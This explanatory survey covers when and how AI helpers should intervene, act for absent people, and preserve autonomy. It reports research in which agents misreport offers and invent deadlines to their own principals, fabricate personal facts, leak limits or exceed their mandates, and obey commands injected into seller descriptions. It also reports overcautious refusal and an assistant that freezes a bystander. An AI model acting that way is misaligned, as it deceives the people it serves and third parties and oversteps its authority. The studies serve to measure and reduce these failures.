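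In *PASTABench* (2026), a model watches a course of action step by step and has to interrupt before it becomes dangerous. The best of 16 models interrupted at the right time in 40.74% of cases. Some models erred mostly by interrupting too early, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and QwQ-32B did more than 60% of the time. Many models seemed to react to alarming words rather than to what was happening. When the testers replaced these words with neutral ones, the open-weight models largely lost their ability to interrupt in time.

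There is probably no single right time to help. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) criticizes most tests of this kind for accepting only one moment as correct, often in invented conversations, and instead uses the judgments of people taking part in a group chat. *FLUID* (2026) counts help as timely from the first sign of need, or from when the user stops speaking, until the help would no longer be useful. Help also counts for more at some points in this period than at others. For example, a warning about a hot pan loses its value within seconds, but a recipe tip can wait until the cook has put down the knife.

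### Suggestions that are easy to ignore

A helper that can't find the right moment to step in can reduce the harm of choosing a wrong one. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a study involving Google DeepMind, tested this approach with 16 employees of a large software company, who spent a week using an editor with AI "partners" they had designed themselves. Each partner had a role, such as finding evidence, and one or more triggers: a pause of five seconds, the end of a sentence, or a selected piece of text. The writer also described the situation in which the partner should step in, such as a claim without support.

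A trigger alone is weak evidence of need. Someone who stops typing may be stuck, thinking hard or rereading the last paragraph. After each trigger, a language model used the writer's goal, the text and the last 15 seconds of keystrokes to select at most two partners whose conditions were met. A small tag with each partner's name appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds if the writer ignored it. If the writer clicked the tag, the partner made a suggestion as a question, and changed the text only on request.

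The participants often ignored the tags to keep their flow. When they responded, they used the suggestions to find ideas and check their own work. They found the partners less intrusive because the tags were small and the suggestions didn't tell them what to do. Over 66 writing sessions, their satisfaction ratings averaged 8.16 out of 10 and rose during the week. All of them already used AI for writing at least weekly, and the study didn't compare the partners with an ordinary editor or a chatbot, so it can't show that anyone wrote better. Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to explore designs, not as a test of whether this one works.

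Their design also shifts part of the problem to the recipient. Writers who can say in advance where they will get stuck leave the helper much less to predict, but they won't think of a partner for weaknesses they don't know they have.

In group conversations, an assistant can raise a hand and wait for permission to speak. Participants in *Jarvis* (2026) rated such an assistant as less intrusive than one that simply spoke, with average scores for "not intrusive" of 4.70 and 3.57. However, they always tried the hand-raising version second, so they may just have got used to the assistant. Under Horvitz's rule, a raised hand or a fading tag is a question that disturbs the user very little, so it is worth asking at lower values of p.

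### Proactive assistants on the market

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects "constantly running proactive AI" to be the next big phase after chatbots and agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees "proactive AI" as the next big phase*. One of his reasons is that most people don't know what to ask an AI for. An assistant that already knows their work can find something useful to do without being asked.

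Several companies were offering such assistants by late October 2026. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026), an investor and blogger, names Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots, GrokBot, Copilot, Anthropic's Duet and a product from a startup called Instinct. He describes assistants that watch a person's inbox, calendar and to-do list, send reminders, and sometimes suggest actions they could take. One found emails relevant to a question in another thread, a search that would have taken him many minutes. Siegler is enthusiastic about these products but warns that people will switch off an assistant that bothers them too often or seems to know too much.

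His evidence is his own experience and that Muse was still at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks after launch. A high ranking shows that people install an app, but not how many of its messages they want or how much time the messages save them. Siegler also thinks proactive messages are the key to keeping people using the product. A company may therefore gain from a message that is useless to the recipient, and an assistant that counts this gain will interrupt at a lower p than the recipient would choose.

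### Privacy as the cost of watching

To anticipate a need, a helper has to observe the person before the need arises, including the many times when they don't need help. LookOut had to read all the email a user opened to find the messages about meetings. Altman's assistant would have constant access to everything a company knows, and The Decoder points out that it would therefore need very different data protection from a chatbot that answers single requests.

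The burden of being watched, unlike that of being interrupted, is the same whether the helper then waits, asks or acts, so it lowers the value of all three options equally and doesn't change the thresholds. It does affect whether the person should let the helper watch at all. Suppose that, with the values in the first table, someone wants help at 20% of moments. A helper that can't see anything should always wait, which is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on average. A helper that always knew whether the person wanted help would be worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Even perfect observation adds only 0.2, so a person who minds being watched more than that is better off asking for help when they need it.

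In Tang and colleagues' tests, models were better at predicting what kind of help to give when they saw more of the recent past, but they improved little beyond five minutes. An organized record of the user's long-term habits raised their accuracy about when to help from 53.7% to only 60.1%. People might also be especially worried about others getting hold of such a record.

Privacy also limits research. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) tests proactive agents on 1,000 generated cases, partly because collecting people's documents over long periods would intrude on their privacy. Tang and colleagues did collect real data, but they blocked sensitive applications such as banking, searched the screenshots for personal details, and let volunteers delete anything without giving a reason. They acknowledge that this may have removed certain kinds of work from the data entirely. An assistant trained on the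 remaining data will have had little practice with medical, financial or family matters, where people may badly need help and be least willing to let a program watch.

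## Acting on someone's behalf in their absence

A helper can usually ask whether someone wants help. This is impossible when the recipient is unconscious or out of reach, and it defeats the purpose when someone has handed over a job to avoid thinking about it. In these cases, the helper acts in the recipient's place. Suppose a woman leaves for a month abroad and asks a friend to sell her bicycle. She hasn't said whether to include the lights, and she won't be there to object if a buyer, who has his own interests, wants to pay in installments. Most instructions are just as incomplete. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that driverless taxis could never serve the public if passengers had to specify every action of the trip.

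A friend who sells a bicycle for its absent owner needs four capacities. The friend needs to fill gaps in her instructions as she would, for example by including the lights if she wouldn't bother to sell them separately. The friend also needs to recognize the limits of the permission she gave, and to represent her interests to the buyer, which includes not mentioning that she needs the money by Friday. Finally, the friend needs to report back what matters to her, such as any promise the friend made to refund the buyer if the gears slip.

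The owner's goals don't determine what the friend has permission to do. If the friend discovers that the owner is paying too much for electricity, switching her to a cheaper supplier would serve her goals, but she only asked the friend to sell a bicycle. The utility formula can include permission either as a restriction on the actions the helper may consider or as the value the recipient places on making certain decisions herself, apart from their results.

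### Mistakes without a conflict of interest

Economists study delegation as the principal–agent problem, in which the principal is the recipient and the agent is the helper. The agent may act against the principal's interests because its own interests differ and the principal cannot see everything it does. If a real estate agent earns a 2% commission, getting another $10,000 for the seller brings the agent only $200. The agent may therefore recommend a lower offer rather than spend three more weekends showing the house. The usual remedies are closer supervision and payment that depends on the result.

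Neither remedy helps a friend who wants to get the owner the best deal but doesn't know that she would rather sell to a student than to a dealer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction about AI shopping agents, attributing their losses to mistakes and not to misaligned incentives. The researchers had instructed the agents to serve only the customer. If a commercial shopping assistant belonged to a company that earns more from some sellers than from others, its users would face both mistakes and misaligned incentives.

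### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

Doctors often have to treat patients who can't make decisions and have left no instructions. Most US states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who should decide as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgment. To test how well surrogates can meet this standard, researchers ask patients what treatment they would want in an imagined situation, such as whether they would want to be resuscitated during a long coma, and separately ask the surrogates to predict the answers.

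David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates correctly predicted the patient's treatment preferences about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than relatives assigned by law, and earlier conversations about treatment made no difference to accuracy. In several studies, doctors' predictions were even less accurate.

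Whether 68% is good depends on how well someone could do without knowing the patient. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule based only on surveys of Americans in general. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, which were easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time, about as often as surrogates who knew the patient (78.4%).

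*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of stroke treatment, shows that surrogates can often agree with patients while predicting their choices little better than chance. In one scenario, surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether 200 patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the patients wanted it, so a surrogate who always answered yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. Across four scenarios, average agreement was 76.5%, but kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between −0.02 and 0.18.

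Later figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71%, with the middle half of results between 64% and 75%. It also includes two small studies from the 1990s in which surrogates were more accurate after discussing treatment with the patient or hearing the patient talk about their values. According to *I Wish I Knew*, however, such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know. If so, the conversations make surrogates more confident but no more accurate, which is a problem because a helper needs to recognize when it is guessing.

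Some of the errors may come from surrogates' aims. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences, and a review in which relatives predicted better when researchers told them to use substituted judgment. A surrogate who wants what is best for the patient may be able to predict that the patient would refuse a treatment and still ask for it.

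A program could predict what a patient would want, instead of a surrogate doing so. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had acted as surrogates supported the idea, though a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use the predictions. The other five would not use them because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether it matters more which decision is made or who makes it. Some patients might prefer a husband's mistaken decision to a program's correct one, and a helper that respects patients' wishes would have to respect that preference too.

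### Digital twins

A digital twin here is a language model that receives one person's real answers and tries to answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that no set of answers captures a whole person, so it requires only that a twin behave as a similar person might have. This is enough for a company estimating how many customers will buy a product, but a helper choosing for one customer needs that customer's answer.

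*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins built from detailed personal data with twins built only from demographic facts. It measured accuracy by how close each predicted answer was to the person's real answer on the answer scale. The detailed twins scored 0.748 and the demographic twins scored 0.746, which is not a significant difference. Random answers scored 0.629. The detailed data did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and people's, but the correlation remained modest.

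These scores look high because even uninformed guesses score well on this measure. If people's answers were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a program that always answered 0.5 would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes a similar point about personality questionnaires. Most models stayed close to what people in general would answer, so their average error was low even though they hadn't captured the individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, and only for some traits. A guess near the average is nearly right for most people but far off for those with unusual personalities.

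Personal data made more difference in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), where models predicted how individuals would rate health messages. Without examples or personal data, the models were right 24% to 39% of the time. When they used personal data to act as "digital twins" of the individuals, their accuracy was in the low to mid-40s, with kappa (agreement beyond chance) between 0.18 and 0.24. The predictions reflected something about the individuals, but most were still wrong.

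Relatives and language models thus often fill gaps about as well as someone who knows only what people usually want. This is good enough for many details, since most people selling a bicycle would include the lights. For the rest, the helper can choose options that are easy to undo. Suppose an assistant is booking a hotel for a traveler it can't reach. A room costs $100, or $110 with free cancellation. If the assistant guesses wrong, the ordinary booking loses $100, and if it guesses right, free cancellation wastes $10. Free cancellation is therefore worth buying if the chance of a wrong guess is above about 9%. An assistant as accurate as the surrogates should buy it, provided the traveler learns of the booking in time to cancel.

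### Agents that buy and sell

Bansal and colleagues built a simulated market in which language models act for both customers and businesses. One customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, messages their agents, compares offers and pays. An order that meets all these requirements is worth twice the average price of the food to the customer, and an order that misses any of them is worth nothing. If the food costs $20 on average, a correct order for $18 leaves the customer $22 better off, while the same order at a restaurant without live music leaves the customer $18 worse off.

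When the agents received the three best-matching restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result, but they did worse when they had to search. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced the customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the listed restaurants. They also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, although a quick reply doesn't mean the meal is good or cheap.

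Some restaurants' descriptions also contained invented awards or commands addressed to the customers' agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the commands often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the restaurants that used them. Newer models have since replaced both. The requests listed everything the customer wanted, so the experiment tested whether agents could shop and resist pressure, but hardly tested whether they could work out what a customer had left unsaid.

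The agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had far less information to work from. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Claude agents then spent a week trading on their behalf without consulting them, and the employees exchanged the actual goods afterwards. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

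One employee received the same snowboard he already owned. The agent had guessed his taste very well but didn't know he had the snowboard, which he would have known if he were shopping for himself. Another agent, while arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologized for a late reply and blamed it on a made-up move to a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human chatting online. The invention did no harm here, but an agent that makes up facts about its owner while negotiating a lease or a loan could get the owner into serious trouble.

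Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of 28 people who saw their results with each model, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. The participants' satisfaction was a poor guide to how well their agents had represented them, though they were volunteers trading cheap items with colleagues and had little reason to examine their deals closely.

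### Negotiating within a mandate

A human who negotiates for someone else has legal duties towards that person. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turns five of them into automatic checks: loyalty, staying within one's authority, confidentiality, candor and diligence. In its tests, AI agents negotiate refunds, medical bills and private sales with a scripted opponent. An agent selling a bicycle, for example, might be told to accept $500 or more, to ask the owner about offers between $425 and $500, and never to go below $425. In some cases the owner raises the minimum halfway through, and in others no acceptable deal is possible and the agent should walk away.

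An agent succeeds if it gets the right outcome without breaching its duties of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. A careful hand-written program succeeded in 92% of the tests using only the information available to the agents. The 17 language models had success rates between 6% and 75%, and 48% of the agreements they made breached at least one duty.

| Breach | Range across the 17 models |
|---|---|
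| Revealed the owner's limit | 2–80% of negotiations |
| Agreed to a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval | 2–23% of negotiations |
| Followed an instruction hidden in the opponent's message | 5–57% of negotiations with such an instruction |

Revealing the limit is expensive. If the best achievable price for the bicycle is $525, the careful program would typically get about $495, or 70% of the possible gain over its $425 limit. When Liu added one sentence to the program that stated its limit, the opponent offered exactly that amount every time, which eliminated the gain. Liu deliberately designed this opponent to exploit such a slip, which real AI opponents often fail to do. The models also ran with their reasoning switched off or set to low, so higher settings might produce fewer breaches.

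Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested whether an agent negotiates worse when the recipient is away. In 11,200 negotiations, the agent either had the recipient's preferences in writing or could consult a simulated recipient throughout. Agents with a recipient present earned 13.7% more on average. A single conversation before the negotiation recovered about half of this gain, which suggests that talking to the agent before leaving works better than only leaving a note. A recipient who replied only with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you" brought no gain. Since another language model played the recipient, part of the benefit may have come from getting a second model's advice.

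When a recipient was present, the agents also misstated facts to the other side, invented deadlines or offered terms outside the negotiation about twice as often. This did not earn them higher payouts, and it also happened when the recipient contributed nothing. An agent can therefore get its owner more money while treating third parties worse, and this can't be detected from the final price.

### Reporting back

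The bicycle's owner will know only what her friend tells her about the sale. She needs to hear about anything she must now do, might have decided differently, or still wrongly believes, but she doesn't need a record of every message. If she expects to find the lights in the hall, the friend should mention that they were sold with the bicycle. The friend therefore needs a model of her beliefs to choose what to report, just as the rescue robot needed a model of the commander's beliefs to know whether the commander had noticed the medical kit in the wagon.

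In Pan and colleagues' experiment, agents misled or pressured their own recipients in 14.3% of the games in which a recipient was present. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. Others claimed to have made counteroffers they had never sent, or gave the recipient a false deadline. These errors all occurred in messages during the negotiation. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Liu asked the agents to report on the finished job, although an absent recipient depends most on that report.

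### Misunderstanding a limit or disregarding it

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model partly because it did not reliably stay within the scope users had authorized, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. An agent that oversteps may not understand the limit, may understand it but fail to apply it while working, or may give it too little weight against finishing the task. A single overstep looks the same in all three cases, but a tester could tell them apart by changing the circumstances.

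| Test | Does not understand the limit | Fails to apply it | Gives it too little weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask separately whether the step is allowed | Often answers wrongly | Answers correctly | Answers correctly |
| Remind the agent just before the step | Little change | Usually stops | Often continues |
| Make the step useless for the task | Oversteps about as often | Oversteps about as often | Rarely oversteps |

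The agent's later report of its actions is further evidence. If the report omits only the forbidden step, the agent probably knew the step was forbidden, although models also leave things out by accident.

The existing experiments give only weak evidence about why these failures occur. Liu's careful program shows that the necessary information was available, so unclear instructions can't explain most of the breaches. A reminder nearly eliminated GPT-4o's errors about Mary and the moldy crisps, so the model had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it. Liu tried changing the prompt on only one model, and success did not rise substantially, which is some evidence against mere forgetfulness in that model. Pan and colleagues' agents proposed terms outside the negotiation, and misunderstanding alone can't easily explain this change in behavior, because the rules were the same whether or not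 a recipient was present. But a second conversation could also have confused the agents, even though the effect remained after the researchers accounted for length.

Excessive caution is also a failure. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", in which a model gives up when it meets an obstacle. An agent that stops at every obstacle is especially unhelpful to someone who can't answer its questions. Testers therefore also need to count the permitted steps an agent refuses to take. An agent that misunderstands its limits will probably both overstep and refuse permitted steps, while one that puts too much weight on finishing will probably make mostly the first error.

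The recipient can also make some oversteps impossible, for example by giving an agent a payment card with a $100 limit. This works whatever the cause of the overstep, but only for limits that someone can specify in advance. It also doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the job by permitted means. Liu tried a similar safeguard in code on one model, and it did not raise that model's success rate much.

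## Preserving the other's ability to act independently

An agent can stay within its limits, finish the job and report honestly, yet still leave someone worse off because that person needed to learn to do the job themselves. A student who asks for an essay and gets one has reached their stated goal but still can't write an essay. The utility formula accounts for this only if the recipient's utility includes what happens after the helper has left. For most artificial helpers, the utility calculation ends when the task is complete, for example when the plates are on the table or the house is finished.

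### Care

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik treats care as a relationship with its own rules. *The cognitive science of caregiving* (2025), by Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, describes care as asymmetric, because the carer has resources that the other person lacks, and altruistic, because the carer gives them to meet that lack, whether or not anything comes back. In the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Care as a Distinct Intelligence* (2026), Gopnik mentions a few studies suggesting that even four- and five-year-olds take unreturned help as a sign of care, as when a mother puts a blanket on a child who never puts one on her.

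Suppose an old man with high blood pressure loves salty food. His daughter could serve his objective interests by cooking without salt, serve his interests as he sees them by cooking what he enjoys, or support his autonomy by making sure that he can shop and cook for himself and knows what salt does to him. Gopnik counts all three as care but gives no rule for choosing between them, and the daughter can't do all three at once if he would choose salty food for himself.

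Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, adds that caring involves more than including someone else's goals in one's own utility. A carer recognizes that the other person's goals differ from hers, and may conflict with hers, and still helps that person get what they need to pursue them. The utility formula can accommodate this, since it keeps the recipient's utility in a separate term, but it doesn't specify whether the daughter should fill that term with her father's health or his enjoyment. Teachers and therapists have a harder problem, because part of their job is to help people form desires of their own, and a helper can't serve a goal that doesn't exist yet. Gopnik makes a similar point in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* about parents, who pass on values that their children may later revise or reject.

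Because the carer has more resources, care also gives the carer power. Gopnik warns that helping can turn into a "power relationship". In the same 2025 symposium, the psychologist Lindsey Powell points out that good carers often hinder a child who is heading for danger, or withhold help so that the child becomes more independent. A controlling parent can describe all their behaviour the same way. Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. Few people object to stopping a toddler who runs towards a road, but overriding the old man's choices would need a much better reason.

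### A model in which the carer leaves

Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Computational Principles of Caregiving*, turns the aim of autonomy into a decision problem. The simplest version has two periods. In the first, the carer and a learner act together. In the second, the carer has gone and the learner acts alone. The carer chooses what to do in the first period so as to make this quantity as large as possible:

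E[U_learner in period 2 | the carer's actions in period 1]

Suppose a parent can either tie a child's shoes every morning, which saves 4 minutes a day, or let the child practice. After 30 days, the child starts at a school where nobody will tie the child's shoes. Over the next 300 days, each failure leads to 10 minutes of fumbling and tripping. The child succeeds 20% of the time without practice and 90% with it.

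| | Parent ties the shoes | Child practices |
|---|---|---|
| Extra minutes spent in the first 30 days | 0 | 120 |
| Minutes lost to failures in the next 300 days | 2,400 | 300 |
| Total | 2,400 | 420 |

Tying the child's shoes saves 120 minutes now but loses 2,100 later. Practice saves 7 minutes on each later day, so it makes up the lost time by the 18th day. Even if the child may not be ready, the parent should let the child try as long as the chance that practice works is above about 6%, assuming that failed practice achieves nothing. This calculation ignores the child's frustration, which could easily matter more than a few minutes.

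People make the same kind of investment when they practice a skill for their own use. The carer's problem is harder because the carer must predict how someone else will learn and won't be there to correct mistakes. Kleiman-Weiner acknowledges that nobody can generally compute the best strategy. A carer can instead arrange the surroundings, reduce the worst risks and let the learner explore safely. Some exposure to manageable risk may prepare a child better than complete protection.

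Taken literally, the model treats the first period only as preparation, so a miserable childhood would be justified if it made the adult slightly more successful. Adding the utility of both periods avoids this, and the parent in the example should still let the child practice under that version. Kleiman-Weiner says care for the elderly should aim to preserve abilities rather than build them, which could mean giving a woman with stiff fingers time to button her own coat. But the model gives little guidance on caring for someone who is dying, because there is no later period of independence to prepare for. The carer has to go by the person's comfort and wishes instead.

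### Why parents take over

The psychologists Reut Shachnai and Julia Leonard study why parents in the US and other wealthy countries often step in more than their children's development requires. Earlier researchers mostly explained this by the parents' personality or culture. Shachnai and Leonard treat it as a decision parents make anew in each situation. The decision depends on the parent's beliefs about the child's ability, which the parent can't observe directly, and on the benefits and drawbacks the parent expects from letting the child try.

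As Gopnik and colleagues summarize this work, data from more than 400 US parents and their preschool-aged children confirmed that both factors affect when parents take over. Parents were often wrong about what their children could do and how much they would gain from trying, and these errors led to unnecessary help. In the shoe-tying example, a parent who thinks a month of practice will raise the child's success from 20% to only 23% expects it to save 90 minutes later. That is less than the 120 minutes the practice takes, so the parent ties the shoes. This parent cares about the child as much as any other and plans correctly, but from a false belief about how much the practice would help.

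If false beliefs cause overparenting, information should help reduce it. Shachnai, Leonard and two colleagues report this effect in the title of their 2025 paper, *Pointing out learning opportunities reduces overparenting*.

Parents with lower incomes took over more in all the datasets, and the researchers are still examining whether beliefs about costs explain this. For some of these parents, taking over may be the right choice even if they know exactly how much the child would learn, because waiting for a child to tie a shoe could mean missing the bus and losing an hour's pay. An observer who sees only that the parent stepped in can't tell such a parent from one who underestimates the child.

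Artificial helpers could make the same mistake. Cao and colleagues' household robot lost points for unneeded help but gained none for leaving someone a task they might have learned to do.

### Helping without knowing the goal

A carer who wants to prepare someone for the future doesn't know what that person will want. Empowerment offers a way to help anyway. It measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens later, so a helper can try to increase it without inferring a goal. The standard definition, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, is:

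empowerment = max I(actions; later state)

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is the uncertainty about the later state before learning which actions the person took, minus the uncertainty that remains after. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among the available actions.

If actions always have the intended effect, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Suppose a man on a grid can stay where he is or move one square up, down, left or right, and can't push boxes.

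| Where he is | Squares he could be on after one move | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Corner, with a box blocking one way out | 2 | 1 bit |
| Corner, with boxes blocking both ways out | 1 | 0 bits |

A robot that removes both boxes raises his empowerment from 0 to 1.58 bits, whichever way he wants to go. If the robot carried him to the kitchen regardless of what he did, his empowerment would be zero because none of his actions would make a difference, even if he wanted to be in the kitchen. Empowerment therefore measures his ability to affect what happens, which a helper with the right goal can overlook. But a helper that considered only empowerment would refuse to carry him even where he wanted to go.

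Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, in *AvE* (2020), trained assistants on this idea. In a grid with movable blocks, they estimated empowerment by simulating random movements and measuring how widely the end points spread. They also tested a simplified version in which people and a program shared control of a simulated lunar lander. The program made the lander easier to control without inferring where the pilot wanted to land. How the help feels can also matter to people sharing control. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people landed at the goal 14% of the time without assistance. An assistant that intervened selectively reduced their crashes, and they rated it above a standard copilot for ease of use, control and autonomy.

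*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaced the random simulations with a neural network that learns which later states tend to follow from which actions. It measures effective empowerment, the mutual information between the actions a person tends to take and the states that follow, rather than the maximum over all possible actions. In the grid with two blocks, the new method did about as well as *AvE*'s. With more blocks, it did much better, while *AvE*'s did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The researchers then tested assistants in *Overcooked*, where a program that imitates people played the cook.

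| Average score by kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | *AvE* | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In tests without human participants, the new method scored best in every kitchen, though a random assistant was surprisingly hard to beat. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the empowering assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full and finishing that soup might have been faster.

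The paper also proves that high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward for the person if the helper looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that the person can reach every state and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all of them. The guarantee is therefore an average over everything someone might want, while real people want only a small part of that. By the standard definition of empowerment, a prisoner with a panel of a thousand switches in the cell has more influence over the next state than someone with one open door, because the switches allow more different outcomes. Effective empowerment reduces this problem if the prisoner has no interest in the switches, but it then depends on the person's present habits. Someone who always does the same thing has no effective empowerment, because their actions are completely predictable.

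People also give up options on purpose. A couple with a baby can travel to fewer places than before, but the researchers say an assistant should not keep people from having children for that reason. They also note that reversing one sign turns the assistant into a program that takes power away from someone, just as a negative weight in the utility formula turns a helper into a hinderer.

### An assistant that stops at decisions

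*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies empowerment to language models that complete code while a programmer types. Such assistants often start well but write too much, so the programmer accepts a large block and then spends time repairing the part based on a wrong guess. The researchers reason that programmers have little influence while they type something predictable and much more when they reach a choice, so the assistant should write the predictable part and then stop.

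They train the assistant without ratings from users. They take a program that a person wrote, cut it at a random point and use a language model to estimate the probability of each next piece of the person's text. They then multiply these probabilities and train the assistant to suggest the longest stretch for which the product stays above a threshold. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

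In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but participants accepted them at a 31% higher rate and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In tests with another language model as the programmer, the training nearly tripled the success rate on difficult problems compared with ordinary training on examples.

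The study shows that people like an assistant that stops at suitable points. It is weaker evidence that the assistant gave them more control, because shorter and safer suggestions would also be easier to accept. The method also assumes that when the language model is uncertain, the person has a decision to make. But a model can be confident about a line that the programmer would have wanted to think about, or uncertain about a variable name that nobody cares about.

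Maximizing empowerment over the next few minutes can also conflict with empowerment in Kleiman-Weiner's second period. A beginner needs practice with the loops and routine code that an experienced programmer finds tedious. Because this code is predictable, the assistant writes it for both, which lets the experienced programmer reach the interesting part sooner but leaves the beginner without the skills that part requires. In principle, a helper could avoid this by maximizing empowerment over years, but it would then have to predict what the beginner will learn, and it could get this wrong, as parents do in the shoe example.

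### Empowering one person at another's expense

A helper usually shares its space with people it isn't helping. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with boxes and walls. The assistant learned to help only the user, either by maximizing the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal. The researchers measured the bystander's effective empowerment over three steps and counted the bystander as disempowered if this was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

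| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the place the bystander wanted to reach, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on that place for the rest of the game. When the assistant that inferred the user's goal could freeze the bystander for three steps, it did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect it treated the bystander's movements as a disturbance. The empowering assistant had less reason to do this, because it assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's options.

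The comparison with a random assistant makes some of these results look worse than they are. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner and the assistant leaves the box where it is. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by chance, so leaving it counts as disempowering the bystander, although the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant. The grids are also only five squares by five, so the three agents are constantly in each other's way.

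Even so, the results show that an assistant can take away someone's options without aiming to harm them. This happens because the assistant serves only one person. The problem isn't specific to empowerment, which did no worse than goal inference when the assistant was weak and much better when it was strong. Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. Among 106 layouts in which the bystander had lost out, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the others, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Empowerment doesn't determine how much of the user's success to give up, so someone has to decide.

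### Keeping options that matter

Adding up options can hide the loss of an important one. A stricter standard, called non-obstruction, requires a helper not to reduce the recipient's ability to achieve *any* goal in a given set:

value attainable with the helper ≥ value attainable without it, for every goal in the set

Suppose a man might want to go to the kitchen, the workshop or the garden, and the numbers measure how well he could achieve each goal.

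| | Kitchen | Workshop | Garden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No helper | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Helper that clears the way to the kitchen and blocks the rest | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4.7 |
| Helper that opens two doors and blocks the third | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Helper that makes every door a little easier to open | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

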